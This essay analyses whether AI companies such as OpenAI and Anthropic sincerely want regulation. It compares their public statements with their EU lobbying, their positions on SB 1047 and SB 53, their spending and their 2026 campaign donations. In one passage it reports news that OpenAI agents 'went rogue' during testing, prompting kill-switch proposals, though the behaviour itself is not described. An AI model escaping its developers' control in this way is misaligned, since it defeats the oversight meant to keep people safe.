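Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, distinguish a real preference from strategic accommodation, or accepting the best outcome still available. Suppose a mild law would cost a firm $2 million a year, a strict law would cost it $10 million and no law would cost it nothing. The mild law will pass if the firm backs it; otherwise Congress will pass either the strict law or nothing. The firm should back the mild law if the chance of the strict law passing otherwise is above 20 per cent, because staying out would then cost more than $2 million a year on average. Another firm, which would make money from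 the mild law, should back it even if the strict law has no chance of passing. Above 20 per cent, both firms back the mild law, and an outsider can tell them apart only by what they said when regulation looked unlikely.

Hacker and Pierson therefore look at what employers wanted before a law was likely. The Social Security Act of 1935 created national old-age and unemployment insurance, and a few prominent employers supported it. But Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who sat on a government advisory council for the bill, thought only about 5 per cent of employers wanted anything like it. Many of those few feared something worse. By contrast, 95 per cent of employers surveyed by a manufacturers' association in 1910 favoured automatic compensation for injured workers. Their support was probably real, because they were tired of expensive and unpredictable lawsuits.

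Business support for a law proves much less when it comes after the law has passed. Most business representatives opposed Wisconsin's unemployment insurance bill in the early 1930s, but employers there soon became enthusiastic about it because neighbouring states were considering more expensive plans.

The political scientist Peter Swenson reads this history differently. He argues that large firms already paying for pensions and other benefits wanted the state to take over the cost so they could compete with smaller firms that paid for none. In *Misrepresented Interests* (2018), he extends the argument to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans that Congress created in 1965, and calls business support for it "genuine, not strategic". He cites evidence that Medicare would save particular companies money, including a 1964 trade union memo on the potential savings for the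 three big carmakers. He gives little weight to the official positions of national business organisations because he thinks they often misrepresented their members. The historian Chapin (2019) largely agrees with him.

Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, had reached the opposite conclusion about Medicare. He compared what business groups and their allies in Congress said at different times and to different audiences, using the groups' own papers, minutes of closed committee meetings and recordings of President Johnson's telephone calls. He found that they opposed the programme throughout, but began to sound supportive as it became likely to pass, in order to promote something smaller. In a February 1965 letter, for example, a man from the National Association of Manufacturers said that industry could strongly support what became one part of Medicare. Broockman considers the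 letter deeply misleading, but Swenson replies that its writer wasn't stating the association's official position.

Swenson also complains that Broockman gives the groups no motive for pretending, since nothing more radical than Medicare was under consideration. This seems unfair, because promoting a smaller programme in place of Medicare is a motive. Swenson's own evidence about savings is also incomplete, because a carmaker that stood to save money had a reason to support Medicare but may not have done so. In *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, his 2019 reply, Broockman again recommends tracing how stated preferences change with the political situation, but a company may change its position because it has changed its mind.

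Broockman and Swenson may both be partly right, since Broockman mostly studied organisations and Swenson was interested in individual firms. An association can oppose a law that several of its biggest members want. Similarly, a letter from a technology trade association is weak evidence of what any one AI lab wants.

### Why these cases give no base rate

These companies are too few to show that most requests for regulation are cynical. Exxon wasn't asking for regulation, which leaves two cases, and DuPont's is ambiguous.

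The bigger problem is that lawsuits affect which cases we know about. Tobacco documents became public because states sued the industry, and *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?* counts almost 800 publications that draw on them. A company that asked for a sensible law, got it and never ended up in court probably has no such archive and would interest few historians.

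Even a large collection of cases could mislead us if we found them through files that courts had opened. Suppose that 100 companies ask for regulation, 80 sincerely and 20 strategically. If courts open the files of half the strategic companies but only 5 per cent of the sincere ones, researchers will see ten strategic companies and four sincere ones. They will conclude that 71 per cent of such requests are strategic, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

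Studies that liken AI companies to tobacco firms also have this problem. Philip Morris spent heavily on getting regulation for reasons it mostly kept to itself, so an observer would be naive to start with a near-zero probability that AI companies have strategic motives. But the observer can't determine from these cases whether to start at 20 per cent or at 60.

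## Comparing what companies say with what they lobby and pay for

Outsiders could learn more about Philip Morris from the terms it set for regulation than from the reasons it gave, and they could read many of those terms in 2001. AI companies leave similar evidence. Their executives testify, their lobbyists write to legislators and file spending reports, and lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests have made some of their private papers public. Anyone can compare these records to see whether a company asks for the same thing in private as in public.

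### Building the record

It helps to date each statement first. OpenAI has said since at least 2023 that it supports regulation, but the kind of regulation it supports has changed several times. It also helps to note whether the company backs a named bill or only regulation in general, whether the rule would be binding, whether it would cover the company's current products, and how likely the bill was to pass at the time.

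The next step is to compare the statements with spending and private papers, though both are incomplete. American companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government and which issues they lobby on. They don't have to say which side they took, so two companies that fought each other over a bill can file nearly identical reports. Federal reports also leave out lobbying in state capitals and in Brussels. Because trade associations file separately, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers 11 technology companies together with their trade associations, which spent a combined $20 million between January and March 2026.

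Election records list the donors to super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. But many political nonprofits can keep their donors secret, and an executive's personal donation doesn't necessarily reflect company policy.

Freedom-of-information requests show what a company told officials, but not what its managers told one another. Court exhibits can include private messages, but each side chooses its exhibits to win the case. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, made public a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman proposed an AI lab to Musk and said that it would of course comply with regulation and aggressively support it. Altman wrote this in private, before OpenAI existed or had revenue to protect, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a speech. But he was trying to recruit Musk, who was already worried about AI and would have liked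 to hear that the lab would support regulation.

### OpenAI's call for licensing and its lobbying in Brussels

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. In his softer written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government "consider" licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Such a rule would have been binding and would probably have covered OpenAI eventually. But Altman wasn't backing a bill, and he didn't say where the threshold should be.

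A month later, TIME published documents it had obtained from the European Commission. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI had spent part of 2022 trying to keep its products out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. The Act puts heavy duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on systems it classes as "high risk". Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they worried that general-purpose systems would fall into that class. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, an early language model, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes.

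OpenAI also used the white paper to ask legislators to drop a proposed amendment that would treat a system as high risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It wanted them to rely on a duty to label AI-generated content instead. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that a system could draft exam questions or job descriptions without counting as high risk. It also wanted to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, a request that a sincere safety advocate might well make.

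OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this new category. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that the company asks politicians for regulation and boasts of its safety measures, but opposes proposals to make those measures a legal minimum.

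This is the best-known example of an AI company saying one thing in public and another in private, but it is a little weaker than it looks. OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT. A company could sincerely have thought in September 2022 that GPT-3 was harmless and in May 2023 that its successors needed a licence. OpenAI gave TIME a similar explanation, saying that officials had asked for its comments and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then.

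The two positions are also compatible, since Altman wanted licences for models above a threshold and the white paper was about existing products. OpenAI asked for strict rules on future systems, which would cost it nothing yet, and resisted strict rules on systems already on sale, which would cost it money at once. A sincere company that thought only future models were dangerous would have done the same.

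But a change of mind does not explain everything. In May 2023, the same month as his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. A Commission official who knew about the 2022 meeting told Perrigo that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like". An early private meeting with the people drafting the rules would be an obvious time for a company that wants good rules to describe them.

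### SB 1047 and the question of who should regulate

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of OpenAI's position at home. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to have safety and security protocols against critical harms, such as help with biological weapons. The state's attorney general would have enforced it.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that national security was a federal matter, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected to the role of the attorney general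 and to a proposed state board but not to any of the safety duties.

Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. One gave congressional backing to the government's new AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third was about teaching people to use AI. Endorsing specific bills is better evidence of support for regulation than general praise, but going by Kwon's descriptions, none of the three would have required a lab to do anything. In August 2024, OpenAI was supporting these bills while opposing the bill that would have bound it.

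Two days after Kwon's letter, former employees wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders about the bill. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), they said they had joined the company to make its powerful systems safe, and warned that AI companies might create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or of helping to make biological weapons. The letter is evidence that some people inside OpenAI took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what Altman or Kwon believed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that autumn.

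If OpenAI's real reason for opposing state laws on frontier safety was that it preferred federal law, it should have gone on opposing them until Congress acted. Kwon's letter had left the states only narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. But in July 2026, when Congress still hadn't acted, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026). He used the term "reverse federalism" for states agreeing on safeguards while Washington worked towards a national standard.

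OpenAI may have objected more to what SB 1047 would require than to who would enforce it, and found the later, lighter laws easier to accept. It may instead have changed its mind about whether states should regulate AI. Or it may have been making the best of laws it could no longer stop, as Wisconsin's employers did with unemployment insurance. Praise for laws that states have already adopted is weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

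### Altman's testimony in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified in the Senate again, before a committee chaired by Ted Cruz. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if the United States copied the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* gives the full exchange.

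Cruz had asked a loaded question, and few witnesses would argue for heavy-handed regulation. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed with Altman. But another exchange at the same hearing supports the same conclusion. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST, a federal agency, to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

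When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman answered, "No, I think some policy is good." He added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far, but he did not say what he had learned. That fear could be an honest reason for dropping the idea of licensing, since a person can trust regulators less and still think AI is as dangerous as ever.

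A licence is a form of prior approval, so Altman went from proposing prior approval in 2023 to calling a version of it disastrous in 2025. New evidence about the danger doesn't explain this well, because he did not claim that the models had turned out safer than he expected. Of all OpenAI's shifts, this one best fits a change in interests. By 2025 OpenAI was part of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that Altman promoted at the hearing, and delaying a model's release costs a company more when it has that much to pay for. The audience had also changed, from a committee looking for ways to control AI to one mainly worried about losing to China.

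### OpenAI's partial reversal in 2026

OpenAI published a plan for federal rules on 2 June 2026. The plan's evaluator could not block a model's release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's provision-by-provision review, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The same week, Altman went to Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models, and asked Congress for more money for voluntary testing at the Commerce Department, as Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes this as OpenAI's usual position, which is to support evaluation and disclosure but resist any rule that makes a finished model go through a government office before it reaches users.

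In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models. It also reports that a bipartisan group of six introduced a bill to require independent security audits. On a visit to Congress on 29 July, Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) says that OpenAI changed its position after two of its agents went rogue, and notes that the White House was due to finish an AI safety framework three days later.

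An accident at OpenAI is new evidence of danger, and Altman could see its details better than almost anyone. Such accidents also make a law more likely, and a company that expects a law does better by helping to write it. New evidence and a change in OpenAI's interests therefore explain Altman's July statement about equally well. The accident explains less about Lehane's praise for state laws, which came eight days before the Reuters report, unless the company already knew what had happened.

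OpenAI has since come to support compulsory rules, at least in principle. In a 2026 post on working with Congress, it called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" with common testing and independent assessment, and said that it expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". That falls short of supporting a specific bill. The compulsory testing it called for also falls short of prior approval, the part of the 2023 proposal that Altman had abandoned. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of a forthcoming model a "productive process". The review gave government testers no veto, which is the arrangement OpenAI had asked for in June.

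OpenAI may have made a firmer commitment in California. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, says that OpenAI endorsed four named safety bills on 9 September, when they were already on Newsom's desk. The article looks machine-written, so it would be unwise to rely on it without seeing the endorsements. If it is right, OpenAI backed specific state bills before they became law, but only when their chances were already fairly clear.

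### Anthropic's letters, SB 53 and the call for mandatory testing

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom. Dario Amodei later wrote that he had published two letters on the bill and had "mixed feelings" about it.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why Anthropic decided to ask for transparency first, and for stricter rules once the risks were clearer. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have forced companies to do a lot of useless work while missing the real dangers. He says Anthropic had already seen this with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the effort.

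The record for 2025 and early 2026 fits this account. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. SB 53 is binding and requires the largest developers, including Anthropic, to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The law's effect on Anthropic's business depends on which companies would have to comply and how much compliance costs them.

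Anthropic also says it prefers one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI gave the same preference as a reason to oppose SB 1047 a year earlier, but Anthropic backed SB 53 anyway, saying that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Although the two bills were different, the comparison shows that a company can prefer federal law and still support a state law, so OpenAI must have had some further reason to oppose SB 1047.

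Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem, because a lab that already has safety protocols gives up little by publishing them. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would require much more. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

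Amodei attributes the change in policy to new evidence, particularly Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. This is plausible, and outsiders can check it because the evidence of the model's hacking skill does not rest on Amodei's word alone. But Anthropic's interests had changed too. Its annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, so it could afford compulsory testing more easily than in 2024. The shift fits both explanations, and they would be easier to tell apart if Anthropic had said in 2024 what evidence would make it ask for binding tests.

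Amodei's proposal was also unlikely to become law soon, which made it fairly safe to propose. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse him of marketing and of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. But Amodei also said Anthropic would put substantial money behind its proposals, and later filings can be used to check whether it did.

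Amodei and Altman have largely swapped positions. In 2023 Altman was proposing licences, while Amodei, by his own account, thought detailed rules were premature. In June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a release, and Altman was in Washington arguing against required approval. If they were responding only to the evidence of danger, they should have moved in the same direction, because both could see what Mythos did. So at least one of them was responding to something else, though it may have been a different view of what governments can do competently.

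Anthropic's record looks more consistent than OpenAI's. Some of that may be because less of Anthropic's private lobbying has come to light.

### Other companies and investors

The table gives a few positions of other large companies and of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. The information on lobbying in Europe comes from Perrigo. The spending figures for Google and Microsoft come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the gifts from Andreessen Horowitz's founders.

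| Company | Position on rules | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Wanted the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act to fall on firms that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on makers of general-purpose systems | About $6.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Took the same position in Europe; told the Senate in 2025 that pre-approval would slow innovation, but supported NIST standards | About $5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 |
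| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI | $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, wrote in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047 | Now belongs to SpaceX, which also lobbies on rockets and satellites |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047; its founders fund a network that wants one national rulebook to override state laws | $25 million from each of its two founders to that network |

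Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all told European officials that responsibility should lie mainly with whoever puts an AI system to a risky use. All three make general-purpose systems, so this position serves their interests. It may also be partly right, because a firm that builds a hiring tool knows more about how employers will use it than the maker of the underlying model does.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to explain as self-interest, since the bill would have covered his own company, xAI, and he had warned about AI long before he founded it. But xAI was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a rule that slowed every company could have helped it do so.

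### What the lobbying totals show

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company.

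Anthropic called for strict rules more loudly than OpenAI and also spent more on lobbying. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, Digi.no reports. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic alone had overtaken Nvidia by the second quarter.

The totals don't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists were trying to weaken AI regulation or strengthen it, so they suggest hypocrisy only if one assumes that companies lobby to weaken it. Digi.no says that the companies are trying to limit regulation, but a company would also need lobbyists to seek a strict law, and Anthropic was asking Congress for such a law in June. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it, and the money could have paid for lobbying on any of them, or on data centres, export controls or government contracts. To learn more, one would need to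 see which bills each company listed in its filings and, if possible, the wording that its lobbyists proposed.

### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

By late September, companies, executives and investors in the AI industry had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits tied to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). These donors were paying for opposite policies. The Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, is therefore misleading in one respect when it presents the donations as one small group buying the policies it prefers.

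Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a federal law that would pre-empt state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Gage also lists $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Gage says that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to Public First. Some accounts put the figure at $20 million, which seems to count only one of Anthropic's gifts. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because an organisation whose other costs are covered can raise money for elections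 more easily.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's work on state laws. If so, Leading the Future's donors expected those laws to hurt them, which is evidence against the view that the whole industry secretly wants regulation.

AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, and more of it went to candidates who favoured regulation than to those who didn't. Gage counts $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. The second figure covers more than Anthropic's side, because it includes two populist groups that draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Either way, Brendan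 Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was wrong when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The spending totals are far below the $180 million that donors gave. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank after the election, and restricted gifts like Anthropic's don't count as election spending.

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat him, and groups that favour regulation spent $19 million to help him, by Rogelberg's count. (Stan gives about $15 million for Public First alone.) Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation. Leading the Future may have been more interested in warning other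 politicians.

This primary shows the sharpest contrast between what people at OpenAI say and what they pay for. On 23 June, a network that OpenAI's president, Brockman, had helped fund finished an $8 million campaign against a co-author of New York's AI safety law. On 15 July, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised New York for its safety legislation. The company can fairly reply that Brockman's money is his own, and that someone can accept a state law while wanting Congress to replace it. But the campaign is still relevant when weighing Lehane's praise, because Brockman gave up money to support it, while Lehane gave up nothing by praising the state.

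Even so, the Brockmans' gift is better evidence of what they want than of why they want it. Brockman may believe that conflicting state laws would make America lose its lead over China, but he would also have reason to give if he only wanted to protect his shares. Amodei's gift leaves his motive unclear in the same way.

Both networks became cautious after the primaries. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the direct spending on the midterms had gone to contested general election races. A campaign finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked AI and its data centres.

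Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered in November, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it spent $4.8 million, though many of its candidates in safe seats won. Public First's Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and is going to Congress. Most of its Republicans lost. All ten candidates the populist groups opposed in the general election lost. Gage warns against giving the money much credit, because most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

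According to Stan, Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it will be back in 2028.

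## Working out who would gain from a proposed rule

Anthropic's donations and endorsements leave little doubt that it wants some kinds of AI regulation. Sacks accuses the company of wanting them because they would hurt its competitors. Anyone can check part of this accusation by working out what a rule would cost each company, without knowing what Anthropic's leaders think.

### Raising rivals' costs

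Economists call the strategy Sacks describes "raising rivals' costs", which means backing a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive competitors out. Predatory pricing loses the firm money at first, and it may never get that money back. By raising competitors' costs, a firm can profit at once, even if none of them closes, because they will produce less and leave it more customers. Some methods, such as a compulsory product standard, may also exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

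In their model, one dominant firm competes with many small ones. If it keeps its output the same, it gains from a cost-raising rule when

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the market price and ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's own average cost. Imagine a rule that makes each customer $2 more expensive for small firms to serve and 20 cents more expensive for the large one. If the market price goes up by $1, the large firm earns 80 cents more per customer. If customers would sooner go without than pay more, the price will hardly rise and the large firm will gain little.

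A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. It doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer, so it helps large firms mainly by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from starting.

Salop and Scheffman also showed that a rule can raise profits across an industry even if it raises every firm's costs equally, as long as other barriers keep newcomers out and customers will accept higher prices. So a rule that would cost Anthropic as much as OpenAI could still benefit one or both of them.

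Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger, writing on ProMarket, offer evidence that large firms tend to support rules of this kind. They trained an algorithm to sort over 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter or weaker regulation. The algorithm was right 86 to 87 per cent of the time. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than firms at the 25th. The link was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. They also checked whether large firms supported strict rules in order to shape them, advertise their own reliability or improve their reputations, but none of these motives explained the pattern. One of their examples is the 2009 tobacco law, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because Philip Morris supported it and smaller cigarette makers fought it.

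These firms make a better sample than the tobacco and chemical companies, because nobody picked them for having been sued. But the research doesn't show how many requests for regulation are insincere, since a large firm may believe in a rule that also helps it. Among firms of the same size, those with more money tied up in plant and equipment tend to oppose regulation. Frontier labs are hard to classify this way because most of their value is intellectual property, but they can't operate without enormous data centres.

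### What compliance costs

Applying this to a particular AI law requires knowing which companies it covers, how much compliance costs, how much of that cost is fixed, which companies already do what the law requires, and whose work it would slow down.

The table assumes a fixed cost of $10 million a year. The largest firm is about the size of Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The last column exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, the threshold in California's SB 53.

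| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $500 million | 2% | 0 |
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |

Without an exemption for small firms, Sacks is right that the rule would hurt startups. With one, the smallest firms pay nothing and the burden is heaviest for firms just above the threshold. Anthropic says it proposed such an exemption. A company that wanted to drive out the smallest startups would have no reason to do that, though a company that proposed it might still hope to burden a mid-sized competitor.

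SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most startups build products on other companies' models, so the law doesn't cover them, whatever their revenue. But a developer above the computing threshold has some duties even if its revenue is small, and more if its revenue exceeds $500 million. So the zeros in the table are right only for the additional duties, and Amodei was exaggerating when he said in August that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold.

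Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A startup that earns $50 million and trains a model that large is probably spending investors' money, so it may find $10 million easier to pay than the 20 per cent in the table suggests.

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, thresholds for catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). They must review it every year, and publish and explain any important change within 30 days. A small staff can do most of this work, and it doesn't grow much with the number of customers, so the cost is close to fixed. Anthropic already has a safety policy, which gives it an advantage over a competitor starting from nothing. The advantage is probably small, since a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer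 Protection analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer, and the estimates for other AI laws are poor substitutes. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17 per cent of an AI system's cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both are for individual systems, not for a frontier lab. AEI (2025), a free-market think tank, put the cost of a California bill on automated decisions at $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. It got these numbers by asking four language models, so they are rough at best. Even the higher figure averages $600,000 a year, only 1.2 per cent of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $50 million.

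A better cost estimate would change how much the rule hurts small firms, but it would still hurt them more than large ones. Any fixed cost is 1,360 times as large a share of revenue for the $50 million firm as for the $68 billion one.

A large lab would have no advantage if compliance costs rose in proportion to spending on training. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases Scott Alexander as saying that safety regulations add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. If every lab paid that percentage, one that spends $10 billion on training would pay $100 million to $200 million, and one that spends $100 million would pay $1 million to $2 million. Sacks's argument therefore depends less on how high compliance costs are than on whether they grow with the company.

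### The argument over thresholds

Besides audit fees, Sacks expects a regulator to create long queues of models waiting for approval. A queue could hurt a startup more than a fee, because a company waiting to release its only model has nothing else to sell. The consultant Eric Miller argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person startup could not staff a complicated compliance programme. He compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for cheap copies of its own medicines.

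Miller's objection is weaker if the startup never has to take the test, or if the government pays for it, because who pays matters a great deal to a small developer. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei's November proposal would have government agencies, or organisations they license, do the testing.

Amodei gave his fullest reply, that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller companies, in a post on X in August 2026. Besides citing the exemptions, he pointed out that Anthropic wants tougher tests for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. He also said that a slowdown should restrain only the best models and leave everyone else free to catch up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the stock analyst Dan Ives likewise argued that Meta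 and other developers could use the time to close the gap (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*).

But this depends on how the law defines the limit. A law that restrains whichever models are currently the best burdens the leaders and helps everyone behind them. If the law instead sets a fixed level of capability, challengers will face the same restriction when they reach it. A leader that had released a model at that level before the law took effect might keep selling it while the others waited. In November, Amodei proposed blocking models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. That sounds more like a fixed level, and so less helpful to challengers than what he described in August.

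Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens. He gives no figures, but a law could affect a company it doesn't cover. A startup might pay more for access to a large lab's model, or wait longer for the next one. Its customers might ask for the safety documents the law requires of large developers. Its investors might worry about what happens when it outgrows the exemption.

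Higher prices are probably the smallest of these problems. If a lab with $68 billion in revenue passed the whole $10 million on to its customers, a startup that spent $1 million a year on the lab's models would pay about $150 more. Delays and paperwork are harder to estimate, and Frazier sensibly recommends looking at what companies experience instead of relying on a bill's wording.

Anthropic answers that harming startups would make no sense because they are among its most important customers. This is a good answer for the tens of thousands of startups it works with, but it doesn't apply to those training competing models, since Anthropic would gain if more startups built on Claude and fewer tried to replace it.

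### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, need separate treatment for two reasons. Revenue thresholds fit them badly, since a developer may earn very little from a model it gives away, and nobody can recall them after release. A government could order a lab to withdraw a model that runs on the lab's own servers, but the same order would do little about a model that thousands of people had already copied, so a regulator would have to do all its checking before release. A law that treats both kinds of model the same could therefore be much harder on open ones, though the impossibility of recalling them is also a serious safety reason for checking them first.

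Miller argues that restrictions on open-weight models would push businesses into buying access from companies like Anthropic. He quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Miller and Bertrand are right that Anthropic has something to gain, because a free model is a direct substitute for the product it sells. But in August Amodei supported testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier, which is far less restrictive than banning them. He also said open-weight models were not enough to prevent concentrated power, because few companies have the computing power to run them.

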